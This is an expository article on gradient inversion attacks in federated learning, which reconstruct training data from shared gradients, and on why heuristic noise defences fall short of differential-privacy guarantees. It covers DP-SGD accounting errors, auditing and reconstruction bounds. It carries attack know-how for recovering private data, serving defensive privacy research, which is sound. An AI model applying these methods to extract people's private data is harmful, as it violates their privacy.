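# Differential privacy as a benchmark for gradient-noise defences against data reconstruction

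## How shared gradients reveal data, and the two kinds of defence

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate holders, such as phones or hospitals. A central server sends every participant the current model. Each participant works out how the model should change to fit its own data better and sends back only that change. For a neural network, the change is sent as a gradient, a list with one number for each adjustable parameter, which is how fast the error on the participant's data would rise if that parameter increased. The server averages the gradients, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and begins the next round.

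An attacker can often reconstruct training data, such as photographs or messages, from the gradients a device shares, even though the data itself never leaves the device. For some years most people assumed that keeping the data there was enough protection. The attack, called gradient inversion, is possible because a gradient is a function of the data used to compute it. Differential privacy (DP) defends against it by adding enough random noise to prove a bound on how much any attacker can learn about one person's data. Heuristic defences add noise, drop part of the gradient or change the model without proving such a bound, and are supported only by the attacks they have stopped.

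### What the server receives

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, which describes two versions. In FedSGD, a participant computes one gradient on its local data and sends it to the server. In FedAvg, a participant takes several gradient steps on its own copy of the model and then sends the resulting parameters, so only the total change is visible to the server. FedAvg needs far fewer rounds of communication. It is also harder to attack, because the update mixes gradients from several slightly different models.

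As McMahan and colleagues argued, an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less, but it may still include whatever the user wanted to hide. They note in a footnote that if the model's input is a count of each word in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

Engineers have since limited what the server can see. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server compute the sum of many participants' updates without seeing any individual update. Google has used it to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). In Google's newest system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), phones upload encrypted training data that only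 secure server hardware running publicly logged programs can decrypt. The gradients are computed inside that hardware, where the operator cannot see them. The attacks below apply wherever a participant's own update still reaches the server in readable form.

### Recovery by division

The simplest gradient inversion can be done with a little algebra, without a search. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that an earlier system for collaborative training could leak local data to the server in this way.

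Take one neuron in the first layer of a network. It receives an input x, say a list of pixel brightnesses, and computes z = w·x + b, where the weights w and the bias b are parameters of the model. The rest of the network turns z into a loss ℓ, the measure of error. Write c for ∂ℓ/∂z, the rate at which the loss changes with z. By the chain rule,

∂ℓ/∂w = c·x and ∂ℓ/∂b = c.

The weight gradient is the bias gradient times the input. Both are in the update, so dividing the first by the second returns x.

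Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and c is −0.4. The participant sends the weight gradient (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and the bias gradient −0.4. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the input exactly. This works as long as c is not zero, and the server doesn't need to know the label, the loss or the later layers. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that the argument extends to a stack of fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before, provided that each layer has at least one neuron with a non-zero c.

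A batch of several examples blurs the result. Add a second input, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), for which c is 0.1. The two contributions sum to a weight gradient of (−0.02, −0.35, −0.17) and a bias gradient of −0.3, and the quotient is about (0.07, 1.17, 0.57). This matches neither input, and 1.17 is not even a possible brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. (Averaging instead of summing changes nothing, since the batch size cancels.)

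The examples stay blurred together only while every neuron responds to several of them. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero and contribute no gradient whenever z is negative. If a neuron fires on just one example in the batch, division recovers that example. The attacker can then compute that example's contribution to every other neuron's gradient, subtract it, and look for neurons with only one unknown example left. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) turned this into a repeated procedure in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. At each stage, they run a candidate through the model and keep it only if the gradient it would produce agrees with the observed one.

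The test used an untrained two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. From one FedSGD gradient, an attacker who changed nothing recovered on average 95% of a batch of 128 photographs from ImageNet and all of a batch of 128 from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures. For the handwritten digits of MNIST the figure was 2%, and for ImageNet batches of 256 it fell to 18%. The attack depends on a fully connected first layer, which image classifiers rarely have.

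### Recovery by search

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole picture, and the simple division does not carry over to them. The attacker can search instead. Start with a random dummy input x′. Compute the gradient g(x′) that it would produce on the current model, which the server knows. Measure the mismatch with the observed gradient g, adjust x′ slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat. In the general form that Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, give for this gradient matching, the attacker minimises

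D(g(x′), g) + λ·R(x′),

where D is a distance between gradients, R is a penalty on inputs that do not look like real data, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the method with the squared distance, D = ‖g(x′) − g‖², and no penalty. They recovered small images almost pixel for pixel, and recovered sentences from the gradients of the language model BERT with a few mismatched words. The test conditions were favourable to the attack. The method differentiates the gradient once more, so they replaced the network's ReLU functions with smooth ones. All the models also had random, untrained weights.

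They also searched for the label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that this search is unnecessary for a single example. In a classifier's last layer, the gradient for each class is the layer's input multiplied by a factor. This factor is the predicted probability of the class, minus one if the class is the true one. Only the true class has a negative factor, so its gradient points the opposite way from all the others, and the attacker can identify the label before searching for the input.

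Geiping and colleagues changed the distance. In their view the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the input. They therefore used a cosine loss, which ignores length:

D = 1 − ⟨g(x′), g⟩ / (‖g(x′)‖·‖g‖).

The penalty R was total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches over speckle. Such a penalty is an image prior, meaning general knowledge about pictures that the attacker has before seeing any gradient.

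In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) showed why the two terms belong together. The best possible attacker looks for an input that scores highly on log p(g|x) + log p(x). The first term measures how probable the observed gradient is given the input, and the second, the prior, measures how plausible the input is in itself. If the participant has added Gaussian noise to the gradient, the first term is the squared distance, up to constants. More noise makes this term less informative, so the attacker has to rely more on the prior. An attack that fails against a noisy gradient may therefore have failed only because it lacked a good prior.

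Comparing such attacks requires a measure of how close each reconstruction is to the original image. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, with higher values for closer images. For pixels between 0 and 1 it is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE), so an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses. Lower values mean greater similarity, and LPIPS matches human judgement better than pixel differences do.

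None of these numbers is enough by itself to show whether an attack has succeeded. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, used the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in the dataset as a reference point for MSE. A reconstruction closer to the original than that is nearly perfect. However, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, found reconstructions that differed from the original pixel by pixel but still revealed what the picture showed.

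Geiping and colleagues compared their cosine attack with the older squared-distance attack on 100 small images from CIFAR-10. On the smooth, untrained network used in earlier experiments, the squared-distance attack reached a mean PSNR of 46 dB and the cosine attack 18 dB. On a trained ResNet, which is deeper and more realistic, the cosine attack did better, with 14 dB against 7 dB. The two attacks also differed in their optimiser and prior, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. It does show that conclusions about gradient leakage can depend heavily on the attack used. Geiping and colleagues also recovered several recognisable images from the averaged gradient of a batch of 100.

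Later tests have been less favourable to the search methods. Guo and colleagues rated gradient matching the most practical kind of attack, since it needs neither a tampered model nor extra data, but found that its results worsen with larger batches, higher resolution and better-trained models. Several local steps of FedAvg were enough to resist it. Guo and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the attacker's reconstruction error, which grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. Defenders cannot rely on this bound, because they need a lower bound on the error and because the proof assumes a strongly convex matching problem (one with a single minimum), which neural networks do not generally provide.

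### Three attackers

The attacker so far has mostly been an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and sends out the true model but stores and analyses whatever it receives. In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues give the example of someone who can read the data on a server but cannot deploy new code there.

A malicious server alters the model before sending it, so that the returned gradients reveal more. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did this by shifting the biases of the first layer so that many neurons fire on only a few examples, using a batch of similar public images to choose the shifts. On CIFAR-10 batches of 350, recovery rose from 13% to 99%. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because participants can easily detect the changes, but this holds only if participants inspect the models they receive.

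The informed adversary is stronger in a different respect. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, defined it as an attacker who has the output of training and knows the training algorithm and every training example except the one to be reconstructed. Mixing examples in a batch does not protect against this attacker, who can compute the gradients of the known examples and subtract them. Balle and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic, but it is useful because a defence that withstands someone with this much knowledge will also withstand someone who has less. The definition of differential privacy assumes the same adversary.

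### Differential privacy

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases something, such as a noisy gradient or a trained model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A record may be one example or everything that one person contributed, and the second definition gives a stronger guarantee. The parameter ε limits how much more probable any outcome can become because of one record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Together they form the privacy budget, and a larger budget means a weaker guarantee. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an outcome that has probability 10% without a given record has at most 27% with it. With ε = 10, the permitted factor is about 22,000, which is too large to limit the probability of that outcome.

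The definition has two consequences that matter for gradients. The first, post-processing, is that anything computed from the output without going back to the data satisfies the same bound, so the bound covers every inversion method, including future ones. The second, composition, is that privacy losses from successive releases accumulate. Training releases a gradient at every step, so a guarantee for one step means little until the losses from all steps are added up.

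For Gaussian noise, simply adding up the values of ε gives a needlessly pessimistic total. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a form of DP that adds up more cleanly. M satisfies ρ-zCDP, zero-concentrated DP with budget ρ, if for every α > 1 and every such pair of datasets

E[(P[M(D) = W] / P[M(D′) = W])^α] ≤ e^(α(α−1)ρ),

with W drawn from M(D′). Instead of comparing probabilities one set of outputs at a time, this limits the averaged powers of their ratio. If one release satisfies ρ₁-zCDP and another ρ₂-zCDP, the pair satisfies (ρ₁ + ρ₂)-zCDP. One can translate back at the end, because ρ-zCDP implies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ)) for any δ above zero.

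The 2024 review by Daly and colleagues lists more than thirty deployed Gboard language models, with ρ between 0.0144 and 1.86, or ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. With the new secure hardware, Daly and colleagues (2026) trained an English model at ρ = 0.215 that performed as well for typists as a production model at 0.641. The formula above converts these values to ε of about 4.7 and 8.3 at the same δ. In the earlier models, the server added the noise after aggregation, so their guarantee protects against people who receive the finished model but assumes an honest server. Protecting against a curious server requires adding the noise to the update before the server can read it.

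The standard way to train with such a guarantee is DP-SGD. As Hayes and colleagues describe it, each step draws a random batch, including each example with probability q, and computes a separate gradient for every example in it. It scales any gradient longer than the clipping norm C down to length C. It then sums the gradients, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier, and updates the model with the noisy sum. Clipping limits how far one example can move the sum, and the noise is proportional to that limit, so the privacy budget can be calculated from σ, q and the number of steps.

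The three-number input shows the separate effects of clipping and noise. If the single neuron is the whole model, its gradient is (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20, −0.40), with the bias last, and has a length of about 0.58. Clipping to a norm of 0.29 halves every entry. This alone gives no protection, because the halving cancels in the division, which still returns (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). With a noise multiplier of 1, each entry then receives noise of standard deviation 0.29, which is larger than the magnitude of any clipped entry. One possible draw leaves (0.07, −0.43, 0.20, −0.03), and the division now returns (−2.3, 14.3, −6.7). The privacy guarantee covers all attacks over the whole distribution of draws, so the failure of one attack on one draw does not establish it.

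### From membership to reconstruction

DP most directly limits membership inference, a much more modest attack than reconstruction. The attacker tries to decide whether a given example was in the training set, which is a single bit of information. In the version that matches the definition of DP, the attacker knows all the training data except one example, and knows the two candidates from which a fair coin flip chose it. If δ = 0, the attacker can identify the right candidate with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This bound is 73% for ε = 1 and above 99.99% for ε = 10, which is practically no limit.

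Balle and colleagues showed that a limit on membership inference also limits reconstruction. If an attacker can reconstruct the unknown example with an error smaller than half the distance between the two candidates, the reconstruction is closer to the true candidate than to the false one, so the attacker can solve the membership problem by picking the closer one. Accurate reconstruction is therefore impossible wherever membership inference is impossible.

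A defence can prevent reconstruction without hiding membership, which is much of why DP is of practical interest against gradient inversion. Membership can itself be sensitive, as in a dataset of patients with one disease, but a social network whose membership is public needs to protect its users' private photographs. Reconstructing a photograph requires many bits of information, whereas inferring membership requires only one. Balle and colleagues found that values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference could still defeat their reconstruction attacks.

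### Heuristic defences

Participants can also disturb their gradients without proving that this protects privacy. One family of defences adds Gaussian or Laplacian noise at a level found by trial and error, usually without the clipping needed for a DP guarantee. Another prunes or compresses the gradient by sending only its largest entries, rounding each entry to a few levels, or keeping only the signs. Yue and colleagues note that engineers designed these methods to save bandwidth, and that privacy was a hoped-for by-product. A third family changes the model or its inputs, for example by inserting a module that randomises the network's internal representation, or by training on heavily distorted images. Zhu and colleagues tested noise, low precision and pruning against their own attack in 2019, and most later proposals have followed that pattern. Balunović and colleagues observed that, apart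 from DP-SGD, the defences in this field had little or no theoretical guarantee, and that their designers had evaluated them against the attacks known at the time.

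## When noise on a gradient gives a formal guarantee

Suppose two participants each compute a gradient on one photograph and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every entry. The first participant's software shortens any gradient longer than 1 to length 1 before adding the noise, and the second's does not. Both gradients have length 0.8, so neither is shortened and the two updates are equally noisy. Only the first participant has a differential privacy guarantee, because the guarantee must hold for any data the software might process. Without the length limit, that includes a photograph whose gradient has length 50, which noise of this size would do little to hide.

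### Three conditions

A formal guarantee requires a bound on how much one example can change the released gradient. The noise must be scaled to that bound and drawn afresh for each release from a distribution that does not depend on the data. The guarantee must also account for the total privacy loss from everything that leaves the device.

The sensitivity Δ is the largest possible distance between the noiseless outputs for two datasets that differ in one example. Gradients have no natural maximum length, so *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) clips each example's gradient to a length of at most C. The paper treats two datasets as neighbours if one contains an example that the other lacks, as do the calculations below. Adding or removing one example then changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C.

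*Concentrated Differential Privacy* uses another convention, in which one example replaces another. The sum can then change by up to 2C, because a gradient of length C may be replaced by one of the same length pointing in the opposite direction. This makes ρ four times as large for the same noise, so an ε is hard to interpret unless its convention is stated.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s per entry, the budget of one release is ρ = Δ²/(2s²). In DP-SGD, Δ is C and s is σC, where σ is the noise multiplier, so the clipping norm cancels:

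ρ = 1/(2σ²).

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, explains ρ using the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed release with the example and its probability without it. If the example was present and moved the sum by the full C, this log ratio follows a Gaussian distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so ρ is the average strength of the evidence that one release gives about the example.

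Steinke also gives an example of why every release matters. An employer who pays for health benefits may see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The employer can learn little about any individual from one such count, but may learn that a new employee is pregnant by comparing the counts from just before and just after her first day.

### The budget of one noisy gradient

Suppose a participant clips a gradient to norm 1, adds noise of variance 0.01 to each entry and releases the result once. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the noise multiplier is 0.1 and ρ = 1/(2 × 0.1²) = 50. At δ = 0.00001, the conversion ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ)) gives an ε of about 98. This slightly overstates ε. The exact condition for Gaussian noise, which Steinke also derives, gives about 92.

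The table gives the same calculation for four variances. Its last column assumes 100 releases, all of which use the example.

| Variance per entry | Noise multiplier | ρ, one release | ε, one release | ε, 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 5,480 | 505,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 500 | 652 | 51,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 50 | 98 | 5,480 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 | 652 |

A hundred releases with noise of variance 0.01 have the same privacy guarantee as one release with noise of variance 0.0001. If the gradient stayed the same from round to round, an attacker could average the hundred copies and reduce the noise variance to 0.0001.

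An ε of 98 lets one example multiply the probability of an outcome by more than 10⁴², which rules out nothing about membership. For comparison, *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) notes that ε = 8 at the same δ corresponds to a ρ of about 1.05. That requires a noise multiplier of about 0.69 for one release and 6.9 for a hundred, which give variances of about 0.48 and 48 when C = 1.

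ε depends on the clipping norm as well as the noise variance. With the variance fixed at 0.01, raising the clipping norm to 10 reduces the noise multiplier to 0.01 and increases the ε for one release from 98 to 5,480.

### Why overwhelming noise can still be weak

Some experimenters report noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which compares the squared length of the gradient with the average squared length of the noise. If the model has k parameters, the noise has an average squared length of kσ²C². For a gradient of length C the ratio is therefore 1/(kσ²). At 0 dB the two are equal, so the noise multiplier is 1/√k and

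ρ = k/2.

For a model with k parameters and a signal-to-noise ratio of S decibels, ρ = (k/2)·10^(S/10). With 10 million parameters, ρ is 5 million at 0 dB. Every further 10 dB of noise divides ρ by ten, so ρ reaches 1 at about −67 dB. If the gradient is shorter than the clipping norm, ρ is larger than this formula gives. Without clipping, the ratio does not give a value for ρ.

In the running example, the noise on a model of this size would have a total length of about 316, against a gradient of length 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is −50 dB, and a plot of the noisy gradient would look like pure noise. Yet ε is 98, because the noise is spread over 10 million directions and an attacker may need only one of them.

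To test whether a particular photograph was used, the attacker can compute its clipped gradient v, of length 1, and take the inner product of v with the release. The result averages 1 if the photograph was used and 0 if it was not, and in both cases the noise gives it a standard deviation of 0.1. The two averages are therefore ten standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them gives the wrong answer about three times in 10 million.

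For the same reason, the general proof does not depend on the number of parameters. In *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019) rotate the coordinates so that the example's contribution lies along a single axis. The other coordinates then have the same distribution with or without the example, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

This attacker already has a candidate photograph. Reconstructing one from nothing requires a larger privacy budget. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues tie the size of that budget to the data's effective dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the data really vary.

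### Noise without a bound

Adding noise without clipping the gradients gives no formal guarantee, because Δ has no upper limit and no finite ε holds. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Diffusion Model Safe?*, tested noise at the four variances in the table and called it differential privacy. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CENSOR*, used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for a baseline that they traced to the DP literature. Neither group describes clipping the gradients first. The values in the table would apply to these experiments only if every gradient had been clipped to length 1.

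Measuring the gradients afterwards does not provide a formal guarantee. If the longest gradient in a dataset has length 5, noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives a ρ of 1,250 for that example, but another dataset could contain a longer gradient. The measured maximum also depends on the private data, so publishing it would release further information about that data.

Clipping without noise also gives no formal guarantee, because the output is a fixed function of the data. An attacker who can compute it for two candidates can tell them apart whenever the results differ. The same is true of pruning a gradient to its largest entries or keeping only the signs. These methods may make inversion harder, but by themselves they do not satisfy differential privacy with a finite ε for any useful δ.

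### Clipping the batch instead of each example

Ordinary training often clips gradients to keep updates stable, and Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping after averaging is usually enough for this purpose. For privacy, the order matters. Suppose the other examples' gradients sum to +5 along one direction and the target's gradient is −10. Clipping the sum to norm 1 gives +1 without the target and −1 with it, so one example changes the result by 2, twice the clipping norm.

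A participant who adds noise as if the sensitivity were C therefore has half the noise multiplier they think they have. In the running example, ρ rises from 50 to 200 and ε from 98 to about 296. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), which describes a library for testing DP software, calls this a frequent accounting error.

Clipping the batch gradient as a whole can still give a formal guarantee if the noise is scaled to 2C. The guarantee even covers a change to every example in the batch at once, since any two clipped results lie within 2C of each other. However, accuracy suffers because the noise is larger relative to the signal. A sum of B separately clipped gradients can reach length BC when they point in the same direction and needs noise of only σC per entry, whereas a clipped batch gradient never exceeds length C and needs noise of 2σC. For 100 examples whose gradients point in the same direction,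 clipping the batch makes the noise 200 times larger relative to the signal.

Clipping each example's gradient takes more memory and computation, and it can distort the average. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example with gradients of 4, −1 and −1. Their mean is 2/3, but clipping each to length 1 changes the mean to −1/3, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

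Dividing by the batch size B before clipping is a more damaging mistake. Clipping each gradient to length at most C and then averaging gives a sensitivity of C/B. If the software divides first, each contribution can still have length C, so noise scaled to C/B is too small by a factor of B. This multiplies ρ by B², which is 10,000 for a batch of 100.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found this error in published code with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on the MNIST digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that the image had been present whenever a model's loss on it fell below a threshold. They guessed this for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. DP limits the ratio of these two rates to about e^ε, which is 1.23 for the claimed value, but the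 observed ratio was about 28. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar test in which the auditor sees every update and applies the inner-product attack directly. One implementation clipped after averaging and claimed an ε of 1.27. The new test showed that the true ε exceeded 35, while older auditing methods had given lower estimates.

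### Noise that depends on the data

Several heuristic defences are designed to add noise where it helps most. In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) imitate an attacker with an image generator and use its output to decide where each medical image needs noise. They add less noise to regions that matter for the diagnosis. They also describe an earlier defence, OUTPOST, which selects gradient entries to perturb based on how informative they appear.

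Making the noise depend on the data may give a better balance against the attacks tested, but it breaks the calculation behind ε, because the pattern of the noise carries information. If the defence leaves some entries without noise, the attacker reads their values exactly, and ε is infinite. Even with noise on every entry, the amount of noise can reveal which data was used. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for one photograph and 0.2 for another. An attacker with a million noisy entries can estimate the standard deviation to within about 0.1% and tell which photograph was used, even if the two gradients are identical. Because the standard deviations differ, no finite ρ holds for this pair.

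Zhang and colleagues' own defence has another form of the problem. It replaces each layer's gradient with a random vector of the same length at right angles to it. The participant generates 20 such candidates and sends the one that lowers the loss most. An attacker choosing between two possible photographs can compute both gradients and check which one is at right angles to the update. The update also reveals the exact length of the original gradient in every layer. As the pseudocode is written, the participant sends the original gradient if none of the 20 candidates lowers the loss.

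Noise that varies across gradient entries can still satisfy DP if the designer fixes the pattern in advance, for example from public images. The worst case is then a clipped gradient that lies entirely along the least noisy entry, so the smallest standard deviation determines ρ. Adding noise to other entries does not improve the guarantee unless separate clipping limits how large the gradient can be on the least noisy ones.

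Independence also requires fresh randomness. If software reuses the same noise for two releases, subtracting one release from the other cancels the noise. *Tight Auditing* mentions that a standard DP-SGD example for the JAX programming library once reused a random seed for different groups of parameters.

### Unprotected layers and rounds

Privacy budgets add up across releases, so a single release with an infinite budget makes the total infinite. A defence that adds noise to only one layer leaves the others readable. If one of those is a fully connected first layer, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient still returns the input. DP-SGD can treat layers separately, but each layer then needs its own clipping and noise, and every layer's budget counts towards the total. With 20 layers at a noise multiplier of 0.1 each, the total ρ is 1,000 and ε is about 1,215.

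Protecting only selected rounds requires predicting when attacks will work. Zhang and colleagues apply their defence only in the first few epochs (passes through the data), because most of the attacks they tried failed after that. OUTPOST also disturbs gradients less often as training goes on. Jiang and colleagues instead increase their noise over time, citing evidence that leakage grows during training if participants also upload batch-normalisation statistics (the running means and variances of a network's internal signals). DP accounting doesn't require predicting when attacks will work, but it must include any uploaded batch-normalisation statistics, because they are also computed from private data.

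Professional software also contains privacy-accounting mistakes. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) reports an audit of DP libraries that found a program counting a privacy loss of ε only once for two noisy measurements, each of which had a loss of ε. The program also used the private data without noise to choose which calculation to run.

### Raising the noise until an attack fails

Increasing the noise until reconstructions become unrecognisable does not determine ε. If a participant clips gradients to norm 1 and stops at a noise variance of 0.01, ε is 98 whether or not the attack succeeds. Without clipping, no finite ε holds at any noise level. Choosing the noise level by attacking one's own private images also makes the noise depend on the data, so the search should use public images.

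A successful membership attack proves that ε is at least a certain size, which is how auditors expose faulty code, but a failed attack sets no upper limit on ε. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if their test with a mislabelled digit had revealed nothing, that would not have confirmed the guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible example. Meng and colleagues found that noise strong enough to stop one attack did not stop another that used a better image prior.

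### What subsampling adds to the accounting

The last column of the table assumes that every release uses the example. With DP-SGD's random batches, most steps leave any given example out, and an attacker who does not know which steps used it learns less. If a procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP and each example enters it with probability q, the combined procedure satisfies (ε′, qδ)-DP with

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)),

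a theorem of Steinke's that *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022) restates. With q = 0.01, an ε of 1 falls to 0.017. An ε of 98 falls only to about 93.4. For large budgets the formula does little more than subtract ln(1/q), because with so little noise the attacker can usually see whether the example took part.

Sampling helps much more when the noise is stronger. Mironov and colleagues proved that for noise multipliers of at least 4 and q below 1/5, the Rényi divergence of a step is at most 4q² times its value without sampling, over a limited range of the order α. At q = 0.01, this bound is 2,500 times smaller than the value without sampling. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 steps at this sampling rate with a noise multiplier of 4. Their accounting method tracks a bound on the moments of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the probability ratio described above. It gives an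 ε of 1.26 at δ = 0.00001, while an older composition theorem gives 9.34. If every step used every training example, the same noise would give an ε of about 432.

Random sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee only against someone who doesn't know which batches contained the example. A server that receives a participant's own update knows that this participant took part, so choosing participants at random doesn't help against that server. Sampling still helps if the participant randomly chooses which of their own examples to use and keeps that choice secret.

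The theorem of Mironov and colleagues also assumes Poisson subsampling, in which each example joins each batch independently. Most software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches, so every example appears exactly once per pass. Abadi and colleagues mentioned this difference in 2016 and assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed that the two schemes can have substantially different guarantees, so an ε calculated for Poisson subsampling may be too low for a model trained on shuffled batches. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found substantial gaps over several passes as well, and described a way to run Poisson subsampling on large datasets so that the training matches the accounting. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for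 DP-SGD* (2026) describes shuffling as the scheme that practical implementations use, so the mismatch still matters.

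## Theorems that limit every reconstruction attack

A privacy budget, ε or ρ, limits how much one example can change the probabilities of a release. Someone deciding whether to contribute a photograph of a car may want a more concrete figure, such as the chance that an attacker reads its number plate. That chance depends on the budget and on how well the attacker could have guessed the plate without the release.

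### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues combined the two in their definition of reconstruction robustness (ReRo). The attacker is an informed adversary, who knows every training example except the target Z. Whatever else the attacker knows about Z takes the form of a prior π, a probability distribution over the values Z could have. An error function ℓ measures how far a guess is from the target, and a guess counts as a reconstruction if its error is at most η. A randomised procedure M is (η, γ)-ReRo if, for every set D₋ of known examples and every attack R,

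P[ℓ(Z, R(W)) ≤ η] ≤ γ,

where Z comes from π and W is the release M(D₋ ∪ {Z}). R can be any function of the release and can use unlimited computing power.

No procedure can push γ below what the attacker achieves by ignoring the release. This floor is the prior success probability,

κ = the maximum over fixed guesses z₀ of P[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η].

In an example from Hayes and colleagues, an attacker wants to read a four-digit licence plate in a photograph and doesn't need the pixels of the car or the street. If all 10,000 combinations are equally likely and only an exact match counts, κ is 1/10,000. For a whole photograph, κ is the chance that the attacker's single best guess is within η of the real picture. Balle and colleagues consider the choice of ℓ and η a policy question, because a picture with a badly wrong background can still show a legible plate.

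### From ε to a success probability

The simplest theorem covers pure DP, in which δ = 0. Fix an attack R. For each possible target z, let S_z be the set of releases from which R reconstructs z to within η. If z was in the data, the attack succeeds with probability P[M(D₋ ∪ {z}) ∈ S_z]. Differential privacy compares this with a run on the known examples alone:

P[M(D₋ ∪ {z}) ∈ S_z] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₋) ∈ S_z].

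Now average both sides over the prior. The release on the right comes from a run that never touched the target, so it carries no information about Z. One can therefore draw the release first, which fixes the guess, and draw Z afterwards. Whatever the guess is, Z lands within η of it with probability at most κ. The right-hand side is then at most κ·e^ε, which gives

γ = κ·e^ε.

If δ is above zero, the same steps give the bound κ·e^ε + δ. Under the replacement convention, the comparison run uses D₋ plus an arbitrary fixed example, and the rest of the argument is the same.

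For the number plate, the bound is 0.03% at ε = 1 and about 30% at ε = 8. Above ε = 9.2, which is ln(10,000), it exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. At ε = 8, the limit on membership inference is 99.97%, so the budget offers almost no protection for membership, but an attacker still fails to read the plate at least 70% of the time. Balle and colleagues also cite a sharper formula for exact recovery from a finite list, which for the plate is e^ε/(9,999 + e^ε), or 23% at ε = 8 and 50% at ε = 9.2.

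The bound κ·e^ε becomes vacuous once ε reaches ln(1/κ), which can be large for complicated targets. If the attacker knows only that the target is a vector of 784 numbers with Euclidean norm at most 1, and considers every such vector equally likely, then κ is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, the fraction of the unit ball that a ball of radius 1/2 fills. The bound is then vacuous only once ε reaches about 543. Balle and colleagues proved more generally that γ falls exponentially with the dimension for such a prior, provided that ε grows more slowly than the dimension. Few real attackers know so little, since anyone who has seen photographs can rule out most vectors of pixel values, which look like static.

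### The version for Gaussian noise

DP-SGD cannot use the pure-DP theorem, because Gaussian noise does not satisfy pure DP at any finite ε. The ratio of the two probabilities has no upper limit far out in the tails. Balle and colleagues therefore proved a version for Rényi DP, which limits the average of a power of this ratio. M satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi DP if the average of the ratio's α-th power is at most e^((α−1)ε). Hölder's inequality then turns the comparison for each target into

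P[M(D₋ ∪ {z}) ∈ S_z] ≤ (e^ε · P[M(D₋) ∈ S_z])^((α−1)/α),

and averaging over the prior gives

γ = (κ·e^ε)^((α−1)/α).

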